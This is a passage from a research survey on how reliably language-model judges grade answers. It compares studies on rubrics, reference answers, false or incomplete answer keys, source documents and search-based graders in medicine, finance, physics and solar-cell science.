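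The most common result was an identical score for the original and the altered answer. On HealthBench, the benchmark where the rubrics worked best, the chance of the original scoring higher was 0.60, counting ties as half. Wrong doses and wrong numerical thresholds were among the errors the rubrics detected least often, although the reviewers agreed strongly that these errors mattered. In one example, a dose a hundred times too high left the score almost unchanged.

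Judges may miss these errors because of the rubric rather than a lack of knowledge. A rubric tells the judge which points to check, but whoever wrote it couldn't foresee every number that an answer might get wrong. A judge can apply such a rubric faithfully and never check a drug dose, for example. Rubrics did better when their criteria covered the specific fact that the error changed.

Farrow and colleagues also tried looking up each claim in outside sources. In 380 pairs whose answers had received equal rubric scores, this flagged the planted error about 78% of the time, but it also flagged claims in 55% of the original answers. Since nobody had verified the originals, some of those flags may have been correct. With an added criterion about fabricated evidence, the judge caught 91% of planted fabrications but often rejected real studies too, especially those published after its training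 data ended.

When judges have a source to check against, they have the most difficulty with omissions. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, gave judges transcripts of medical consultations with notes that were either correct or contained one error. Across eight judge designs, judges scored the faulty note lower than the correct one in 79–94% of pairs when a fact had been added or altered, but in only 50–63% when a fact was missing, little better than chance.

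Changing the wording, voting and automatic prompt improvement mostly made the judges stricter or more lenient. Listing the facts in the transcript and checking the note for each one worked better, as it had for Zhang's incomplete answers. One version found only 37% of the omissions and wrongly flagged 6% of complete notes. Fox and colleagues cite an earlier study in which physicians caught omissions about as often as outright errors, which suggests that this weakness with omissions is particular to language models.

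In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) took correct records of AI agents working in a simulated hospital system and made 416 faulty copies, each with one error, such as a wrong dose or a skipped blood test. Six open-weight judges given only the final answer couldn't tell faulty records from correct ones, and flagged 56% of the correct ones. When given the agent's full record, including the data the system had returned, they flagged 84% of the faulty records and 6% of the correct ones.

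Even then, the judges flagged 93% of doses ten times too high or too low, but only 49% of cases where the agent misreported a value from the patient's record. Ghafouri read 40 explanations for "safe" verdicts and found nine in which the judge acknowledged the contradiction with the record but still passed the agent. Showing the judges the agent's reasoning made them worse at catching misreported values, which is consistent with the experiments on fluent reasoning.

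A set of fixed rules caught 71% of the planted errors, and the rules combined with a majority vote of the judges caught 97%. The rules were good at detecting missing steps, while the judges detected wrong codes and units.

### Why the results differ

The field explains less of the difference in judges' performance than these figures suggest. Judges spotted wrong doses well in Ghafouri's experiment and poorly in Farrow and colleagues' rubric study, though both concern medicine. Ghafouri's judges had the patient's data and looked for any error, while Farrow and colleagues' judges checked criteria that often didn't mention the dose. Some of the doses in the rubric study may also have been wrong by less than a factor of ten. Comparisons across fields are weaker still, because the judges, the instructions and the mix of errors all differ.

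Specialized training doesn't guarantee a better judge. MedGemma 27B, which Google trained further on medical material, missed four of nine tenfold overdoses in Ghafouri's experiment, while the general model of the same size missed none. MedGemma was also the worst at finding errors in the German letters. These results come from only one medical model, though, and its medical training may have weakened its ability to follow grading instructions.

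The Thai study offers some evidence that knowing the law helps a model grade answers, even when it has the official answer. Eight of the study's judges also sat the exam. The three with the best results had average correlations with the three examiners of 0.57–0.68, and the other five had 0.27–0.55. Akarajaradwong and colleagues conclude that exam results didn't predict how the judges would grade, but they based this on each judge's agreement with the two lenient examiners minus its agreement with the strict one. Eight models are too few to settle the matter.

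The Korean judge was probably stricter than the others largely because it had a reference answer. In *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026), a judge that had the correct answers to questions about medical images agreed with a human annotator on 96.5% of free-text responses, though the annotator was not a clinician. Lack of knowledge is a less likely explanation for the programming judges' leniency, since most of them could probably have fixed a high-school program themselves. But many different comments on a program can be correct, and a judge that accepts any plausible comment will accept many wrong ones.

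A judge's apparent quality depends on how researchers combine the experts' opinions. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* found agreement rates between 66% and 96% in 13 studies. In one of those studies, the judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51%.

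## Experiments that give or withhold a reference answer

Judges that are given a reference answer usually also grade different subjects, follow different instructions and look for different errors than judges without one. To measure the effect of the reference, researchers have the same judge grade the same answers with and without it. Doddapaneni and colleagues came close to this in 2024, but they counted missed errors differently in the two conditions.

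The answers in the experiments below mostly come from language models and read fluently. The researchers didn't vary how polished the answers were, so their results mainly concern the information a judge has.

### Finance questions a judge can't answer

For *No Free Labels* (2025), Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues had financial professionals write 160 questions with worked answers, spending about an hour on each. In one question, Abigail leases telephones for two years from April 1, 2023. She pays $3,000 immediately, $9,000 a year later and $9,000 at the end of the lease. The question is how the lease affects her accounts for 2023. The expert's answer spreads the $21,000 evenly over the two years, so the expense for the nine months to December is $7,875, of which $4,875 is still unpaid. A judge that doesn't know to spread the cost this way has little reason to object to an answer that records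 only the $3,000.

Six language models answered these questions and 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, for a total of 1,200 answers. Three annotators checked each answer against the correct solution and counted it as wrong if any part was wrong. The researchers set aside the 14% of answers on which the annotators reached no clear verdict.

Five of the models, all from 2024, then acted as judges. The table shows their chance-corrected agreement with the annotators (κ) when they chose between a right and a wrong answer. It separates questions the judge had itself answered correctly from those it had got wrong.

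| Judge | Answered correctly: no reference | Own answer as reference | Expert's reference | Answered wrongly: no reference | Own answer as reference | Expert's reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
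| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

Without a reference, every judge did much worse on the questions it couldn't answer, as the solver model predicts. Missing knowledge explains most of the gap, since the expert's reference raised GPT-4o's κ on those questions from 0.30 to 0.83. Their answers might also be harder to grade, because the questions are probably harder for everyone.

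Using its own answer as the reference helped a judge on questions it could answer correctly and usually hurt it on the others, because it was comparing both answers with an incorrect reference. A developer rarely knows in advance which questions a judge can answer.

A good reference can make up for a weaker model. When the judges marked one answer at a time, Qwen 2.5 7B with the experts' references had a κ of 0.54 on questions it could answer and 0.56 on the rest. GPT-4o, using its own answers as references, had 0.52 and 0.13. The result was mixed in pairwise comparison, where GPT-4o still did better on the questions it could answer. The two judges could answer different questions, so the figures don't cover identical sets.

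A model can write the reference, but a person has to check it. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, κ across the five judges was 0.69 with the experts' references and 0.61 with GPT-4o's answers, which people had verified. It was 0.46 with no reference, 0.50 with the reference for a different question, and 0.21 with an expert's answer that a person had edited to make it wrong. MT-Bench supplies GPT-4's answers as references for its maths and reasoning questions, but Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 answers were wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning.

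The judges were also more likely to accept a wrong answer if they had written it themselves, and the experts' references narrowed that gap. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) had already found that models given the reference graded answers accurately even when they had answered the question wrongly themselves, and that they showed no significant preference for their own answers.

### Solar-cell questions with computed answers

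Experts disagree about some marks, which limits how precisely anyone can use those marks to measure a judge's errors. Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026) avoided this problem in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* by using 755 questions about perovskite solar cells, a newer alternative to silicon ones. A program calculated every answer from 45,441 records of experimental cells. Some questions ask for one paper's result, and others for a count, a median, a comparison or a trend across many papers.

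Six systems, all using Qwen3-14B, answered each question in a few sentences, which produced 4,530 answers. One answered from memory and was right 4.2% of the time. Four searched the literature first and were right 13.6–19.6% of the time. The sixth could also query the database and was right 52.6% of the time.

Three judges graded the answers under three conditions. In the first, they received the computed answer and a rule for how close a figure had to be, such as within 5% for a median. In the second, they received up to eight retrieved passages, along with any database queries and their results. In the third, they saw only the question and the answer. The last column below gives the overall accuracy implied by each judge's verdicts. The true accuracy is 20.4%.

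| Judge | Material | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | κ | Implied accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Reference | 0.1% | 2.3% | 0.98 | 20.1% |
| | Passages | 8.9% | 33.2% | 0.58 | 20.8% |
| | Neither | 11.1% | 30.7% | 0.56 | 23.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | Reference | 10.3% | 16.6% | 0.67 | 25.2% |
| | Passages | 30.1% | 40.9% | 0.23 | 36.0% |
| | Neither | 45.7% | 41.1% | 0.09 | 48.4% |
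| Qwen3-8B | Reference | 17.0% | 7.3% | 0.62 | 32.5% |
| | Passages | 25.6% | 44.5% | 0.25 | 31.7% |
| | Neither | 58.0% | 22.4% | 0.11 | 62.1% |

With the reference answer, Claude Opus had to compare two figures under a stated tolerance, and it made almost no mistakes. The small judges still accepted 10–17% of the wrong answers when they had the reference, so a reference doesn't fully compensate for a weak judge.

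When the small judges had neither the reference nor the passages, their verdicts were nearly useless. Only about 25% of the answers Qwen3-14B accepted were correct, compared with 20% if it had accepted every answer. About 62% of the answers Opus accepted were correct.

Without a reference answer, the small judges' verdicts would have ranked the worst system first. Qwen3-14B correctly ordered 13 of the 15 possible pairs of the six systems when it had the reference, but only 8 when it didn't. Without the reference, it accepted 67.9% of the wrong answers from the system that used only its memory, and Qwen3-8B accepted 91.3%. Qwen3-14B had written those answers, so as a judge it probably shared many of the mistakes. That can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3-8B accepted even more of them, although the two models come from the same family and may have learned many of the same errors.

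Opus ordered all 15 pairs correctly with the reference and 13 without it. It was weakest at judging the system that queried the database. Without a reference, Opus accepted 46.6% of that system's wrong answers, compared with 6–11% for the systems that searched the literature. The database system produced only about a tenth of the wrong answers but accounted for about 40% of Opus's false acceptances.

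An answer from a database can give an exact figure and still come from a faulty query. Some queries calculated a mean instead of a median, and others used a loose filter that mixed lead-free tin cells with tin–lead ones. Neither mistake is visible in the finished sentence. Opus accepted 26.0% of these wrong answers when it could read the queries and their results, and 0.8% when it had the reference answer. However, Opus graded in batches, most of which held answers from a single system, so it may have become more lenient when most of the answers in a batch looked sound.

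The passages helped Opus very little, raising its discriminability (d′) from about 1.7 to 1.8. Many of the questions concern dozens or hundreds of papers, so a judge that reads all eight passages correctly still can't check a median over all of those papers. Opus's κ on comparisons and trends was at most 0.09 without the reference, and rose to 0.90 and 0.92 with it.

Passages didn't stop Opus from accepting wrong answers to questions about a single paper either. It accepted 35.0% of those answers without passages and 30.0% with them. A solar-cell paper typically reports its best cell alongside control cells and earlier designs. If an answer gives an efficiency of 16.5% and a passage contains that number, the judge may still be unable to tell which cell the number describes.

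The small judges gained more from the passages, though part of the change came from stricter judging. With them, Qwen3-8B accepted 25.6% of wrong answers, down from 58.0%, but rejected 44.5% of correct ones, up from 22.4%.

When Opus was given passages, its verdicts implied an overall accuracy of 20.8%, almost exactly the true figure, but only because it wrongly accepted about as many answers as it wrongly rejected. A developer who compared only the totals would have concluded that the judge was reliable. Errors can cancel in the same way to make AICET's veto look better than it is.

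### Generosity without a reference

In *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, Kranti and Vajjala (2026) tested small judges in three languages and also found that they tended to give credit for wrong answers when they had no reference. Adding a reference reversed up to 85% of the verdicts in some settings, and where people had also marked the answers, the changes generally brought the verdicts closer to the human marks. Kranti and Vajjala recommend checking a judge on a sample of answers with references before relying on it without them.

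*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judges on responses to 5,000 prompts and found that their ratings clustered near the top of the scale, probably because most responses seem good when a judge sees them alone. A judge that gives nearly every response a high score has little room to rate accurate answers above those that only seem good.

A strong judge can be more likely to reject a correct answer than to accept a wrong one. Without a reference, Claude Opus rejected nearly a third of the correct solar-cell answers and accepted only a ninth of the wrong ones. The gain from a reference can be modest. A review, *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), lists a study in six languages whose best judge had a κ of 0.69–0.75 with references and 0.63–0.68 without.

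### False references

A reference helps only if the judge uses it, and a judge may instead trust its own knowledge. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Judging Against the Reference* by replacing the correct reference with a false one. Some false references were plausible, such as "glaciers" instead of "volcanoes" for a question about what Iceland consists of. Others were taken from unrelated questions, such as the actor Bing Russell for a question about Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*.

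Thirteen judges graded two answers against each reference, one true and one that repeated the false reference. The judges were told to grade by the reference, so when it was false they should have rejected the true answer and accepted the false one. GPT-5 nearly always did, and its accuracy by this standard fell by at most 2.8 percentage points when the reference was false. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by up to 48.7 points.

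The judges disobeyed in two quite different ways, which the average does not distinguish. The table shows how often four judges followed the false reference on SciQ, a set of science questions.

| Judge | True answer rejected, unrelated reference | True answer rejected, plausible reference | Matching false answer accepted, unrelated reference | Matching false answer accepted, plausible reference |
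|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.5% | 93.7% | 14.0% | 60.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 42.1% | 63.5% | 30.3% | 94.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 23.1% | 40.8% | 47.1% | 97.3% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 74.6% | 94.2% | 94.4% | 97.2% |

When given a false reference answer, GPT-4o behaved as if an answer had to agree with both the reference and its own knowledge. It usually rejected the true answer because it contradicted the reference, and often rejected the false answer because it contradicted what the model had learned in training. When the false reference was plausible, Llama and Qwen 2.5 came closer to accepting any answer that agreed with either the reference or their own knowledge. They accepted almost every false answer that matched the reference, and many true answers that didn't.

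Lee and colleagues count every departure from the reference as a failure. But if the aim is to catch factual errors, GPT-4o's refusal to accept Bing Russell is a success. Such a refusal does harm when the reference is right and the judge's knowledge is out of date, for example after someone breaks a record or a new person takes office. The results are more encouraging for these cases, because judges followed the reference more readily on facts that change quickly. They resisted most on stable facts and when the false reference named somebody famous. When the replacement reference matched what the judge already believed, the problem almost disappeared.

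Changing the prompt helped only partly. When the references were unrelated to the question, telling GPT-4o to rely solely on the reference reduced its loss on SciQ from 48.7 to 34.1 points, but asking it to reason first increased the loss to 66.2. In the Mowgli example, the judge wrote that the reference was incorrect, named Shere Khan as the real enemy and rejected the answer. When the references were plausible, reasoning first made GPT-4o follow them more often.

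In physics marking, judges followed false reference solutions, which made their marking considerably worse. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, had five judges mark GPT-3.5's answers to 1,151 school and textbook questions. The judges marked each answer without a reference solution, with the official solution, and with a false one. A language model created the false solutions by making small changes, such as changing a sign, doubling the main number or moving it by a factor of ten.

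The researchers measured marking error as the average distance between the judge's mark and the human mark, as a share of the marks available. Over all the answers, the error was 0.09–0.19 with no solution, 0.07–0.11 with the official solution and 0.22–0.38 with the false one. On the 652 answers that deserved full marks, it was about 0.04–0.12 in the first two conditions and 0.29–0.60 with the false solution, which means the judges withheld an average of 29–60% of the marks these answers had earned.

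The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Yeadon and colleagues' most striking result concerns correct answers marked against a false solution, and in Lee and colleagues' test GPT-4o also rejected most correct answers when the reference was false. It resisted the false reference mainly when the answer repeated the falsehood, a case the physics study didn't set up. The false physics solutions were also only slightly wrong, so they more closely resemble the plausible references in Lee and colleagues' test, which judges followed more often. The physics judges didn't defer completely either, since they left 40–71% of the marks in place.

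The choice of judge probably also matters. With false physics solutions, GPT-5.2 had one of the largest errors, 0.38, and Gemini 3 Pro had the smallest, 0.22. GPT-5.2's predecessor, GPT-5, followed the supplied references most closely in Lee and colleagues' main results. But the two studies had no judges in common, and the physics prompt included an instruction to be strict, so the designs can't separate the effects of the model, the prompt and the subject. Testing one set of judges on both kinds of answer, with false references ranging from slightly wrong to absurd, would better separate these effects.

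If the answer key contains a plausible mistake, a judge that always follows the key will pass every answer that repeats the mistake and fail the correct ones.

### Correct answers that the reference leaves out

A true reference can still mislead a judge if it lists only some of the acceptable answers. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) examined 624 answers to open-ended questions. A judge that relied on the references wrongly rejected 66 of the answers and wrongly accepted 5. Most of the wrongful rejections occurred where the references were incomplete.

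The same fault affects published datasets. People checked a sample from EVOUNA, a collection of chatbot answers to factual questions, by looking up the facts instead of consulting the reference list. They estimated that about 30% of the answers labeled incorrect were correct, and that about 4% of those labeled correct were incorrect. Overly strict labels may therefore explain some of the apparent leniency of judges on such datasets.

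In a physics marking experiment, all five judges working without the official solutions gave full marks to 13 answers that human markers had given zero. One question asked for the total force on the bottom of a swimming pool. GPT-3.5 calculated 4,198,320 newtons, which is the force from the water alone. The official answer is about seven times larger because it includes the weight of the air above. When the judges had the official solutions, the number of these unanimous mistakes fell from 13 to 2.

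Yeadon and colleagues attribute the original 13 to the answers' plausible formatting, which included sensible units and scientific notation. But they didn't vary the formatting, and a shared mistake would explain the pool question equally well, since a judge could easily leave the air pressure out of its own calculation too.

Meanwhile, the number of correct answers that all five judges gave zero rose from 9 to 12. One rejected answer gave the difference between a soccer field and an American football field as 9.361 yards, while the textbook gives 9.4. Other cases involved rough estimates or differently worded explanations. A solution gives the judge a figure to compare against, but it often doesn't include an acceptable margin of error.

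### One right answer or many

How much a reference helps depends on how many good answers a task allows. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, compared two tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. In the first, the judge checked answers to questions with a single correct answer, and the source was a short text containing the relevant facts. In the second, it looked for false sentences in news summaries, with the full article as the source and a good summary written by a person as the reference.

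The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the share of wrong items the judge flags and the share of correct items it leaves alone. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Material shown to the judge | Questions with one answer | News summaries |
|---|---|---|
| No reference or source | 0.645 | 0.565 |
| Reference only | 0.919 | 0.552 |
| Source only | 0.852 | 0.769 |
| Reference and source | about 0.90 | 0.618 |

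The reference helped the judge more than the source did on the questions, but it didn't help on the summaries, where adding it to the article removed most of the improvement the article had produced. Two good summaries of one article can include different facts, so a true sentence that the reference summary omits looks unsupported, and the judge flags it. The judge wrongly flagged 31% of correct sentences when it had only the article, and 70% when it had the article and the reference. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the judge relies on the reference because comparing two short summaries is easier than finding the right passage in an article, but they didn't test this.

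These gains come mostly from fewer false alarms, not fewer missed errors. On the questions with one answer, the judge flagged 54% of correct answers without the reference and 4% with it. Judging from its balanced accuracy, it missed about 17% of wrong answers without the reference and 12% with it. On the summaries, giving it the article increased the share of errors it missed from 7% to 16%. The prompt listed the kinds of defect to look for, which probably made the judge too quick to flag errors. Judges that only decide whether an answer is right, like the small ones in the solar-cell study, miss more errors, which leaves more for a reference to correct.

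The result on summaries comes from one dataset and one judge. The result on questions with one answer was exploratory, though two repetitions gave almost the same figure.

Essays may be an even harder case. Yeadon and colleagues gave judges a marking guide for physics essays, and it didn't improve their rankings. But the human markers' rankings hardly agreed with each other, with an average correlation of 0.05, so the judges had no reliable ranking to match.

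### Source documents

When a question has many acceptable answers, the source document is a better standard than a reference answer. Kumar and colleagues tested three judges (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8) on 1,100 claims from 11 datasets, with and without the source document. Balanced accuracy was 0.565–0.587 without the document and 0.775–0.795 with it. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but even the least accurate judge with the document beat the most accurate one without it.

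One example shows how a careful tone can hide an error. A user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and an assistant replied that the passages it had found didn't allow it to determine the cost, although one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. A judge that saw only this reply found no fault with it in three separate runs, but it caught the mistake once it could read the passages.

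When given an unrelated document of similar length instead of the true source, a judge raised 20.9 false complaints per error-free answer, compared with 12.4 with no document and 7.5 with the true source. Extra material did less harm, as mixing the true source with as many as ten irrelevant documents lowered the share of errors found by only 2–5 percentage points. Providing only the most relevant 11% of a source preserved almost all of its benefit. In two harder settings, dialogue and the summarization of long documents, providing the source raised balanced accuracy by only 1–3 points.

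This helps explain why the passages in the solar-cell study made so little difference. A news article contains everything its summary should say, but eight passages contain only a small part of the evidence for a statistic about the whole literature. A judge needs a reference that covers the claim, and even a long document may not cover it.

False complaints matter because other systems may act on them. In one test, a judge saw the question but not the source, and the answers became worse when a model revised them to follow the judge's feedback. In a separate test of following instructions, the judge saw neither the request nor its requirements. Revising to follow its feedback lowered the share of requirements met from 84% to 70%, while simply telling the model to revise raised it to 87%.

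### Judges that search for evidence

Without an answer key or a source document, a judge can look for evidence itself. Feng, Zhang and Chen built a grader called FactForm that combines a reference list with a search of Wikipedia:

1. A language model reads the question, but not the answer, and writes up to three search queries. A program keeps about 4,000 characters of the most relevant passages.
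2. The model condenses them into a short note of facts, or records that they don't settle the question.
3. The judge compares the answer with the reference list. If they match, the answer gets full credit without any use of the note.
4. If they don't match, the note decides. Support earns a score of 1 and contradiction a score of 0.
5. If the answer differs from the references and the note doesn't help, the judge relies on its own knowledge. It gives 0.75 for an answer it thinks correct, 0.5 if it is unsure and 0 for one it thinks wrong.

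A false statement on the point the question asks about cuts the score to a quarter, even if the answer matches a reference. The judge's overall impression also contributes slightly to the final score.

The researchers fixed the method before testing it on new answers. People had checked 384 of these answers against the facts. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash judged the answers. The table compares FactForm with the best judge that had only the reference list.

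| Grader | Average score given to wrong answers | Average shortfall on correct answers | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| References only | 0.027 | 0.198 | 0.112 |
| FactForm | 0.073 | 0.082 | 0.077 |

With search, the grader was therefore fairer to correct answers and more lenient toward wrong ones. Some of that leniency comes from the half point an answer can earn when the judge is unsure. FactForm also differs from the simpler judge in its form and scoring, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the search. A developer worried mainly about missed errors would have done better with the references alone, but would have rejected many more correct answers.

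Searching for the claims in an answer can cause the opposite problem. Farrow and colleagues' search found most of the errors planted in medical answers but also flagged claims in over half of the unaltered answers. The medical answers were long and contained many claims, while Feng, Zhang and Chen's questions had short factual answers that Wikipedia often covers.

Searching from the question alone helps against a persuasive wrong answer, because nothing in the answer can bias the search toward evidence that favors it. If the question is what happens to a phone left charging past 100%, FactForm would look for facts about charging, and an invented paper in the answer wouldn't affect the note. But FactForm also wouldn't look for the paper, so a fake citation attached to a correct answer could go unnoticed.
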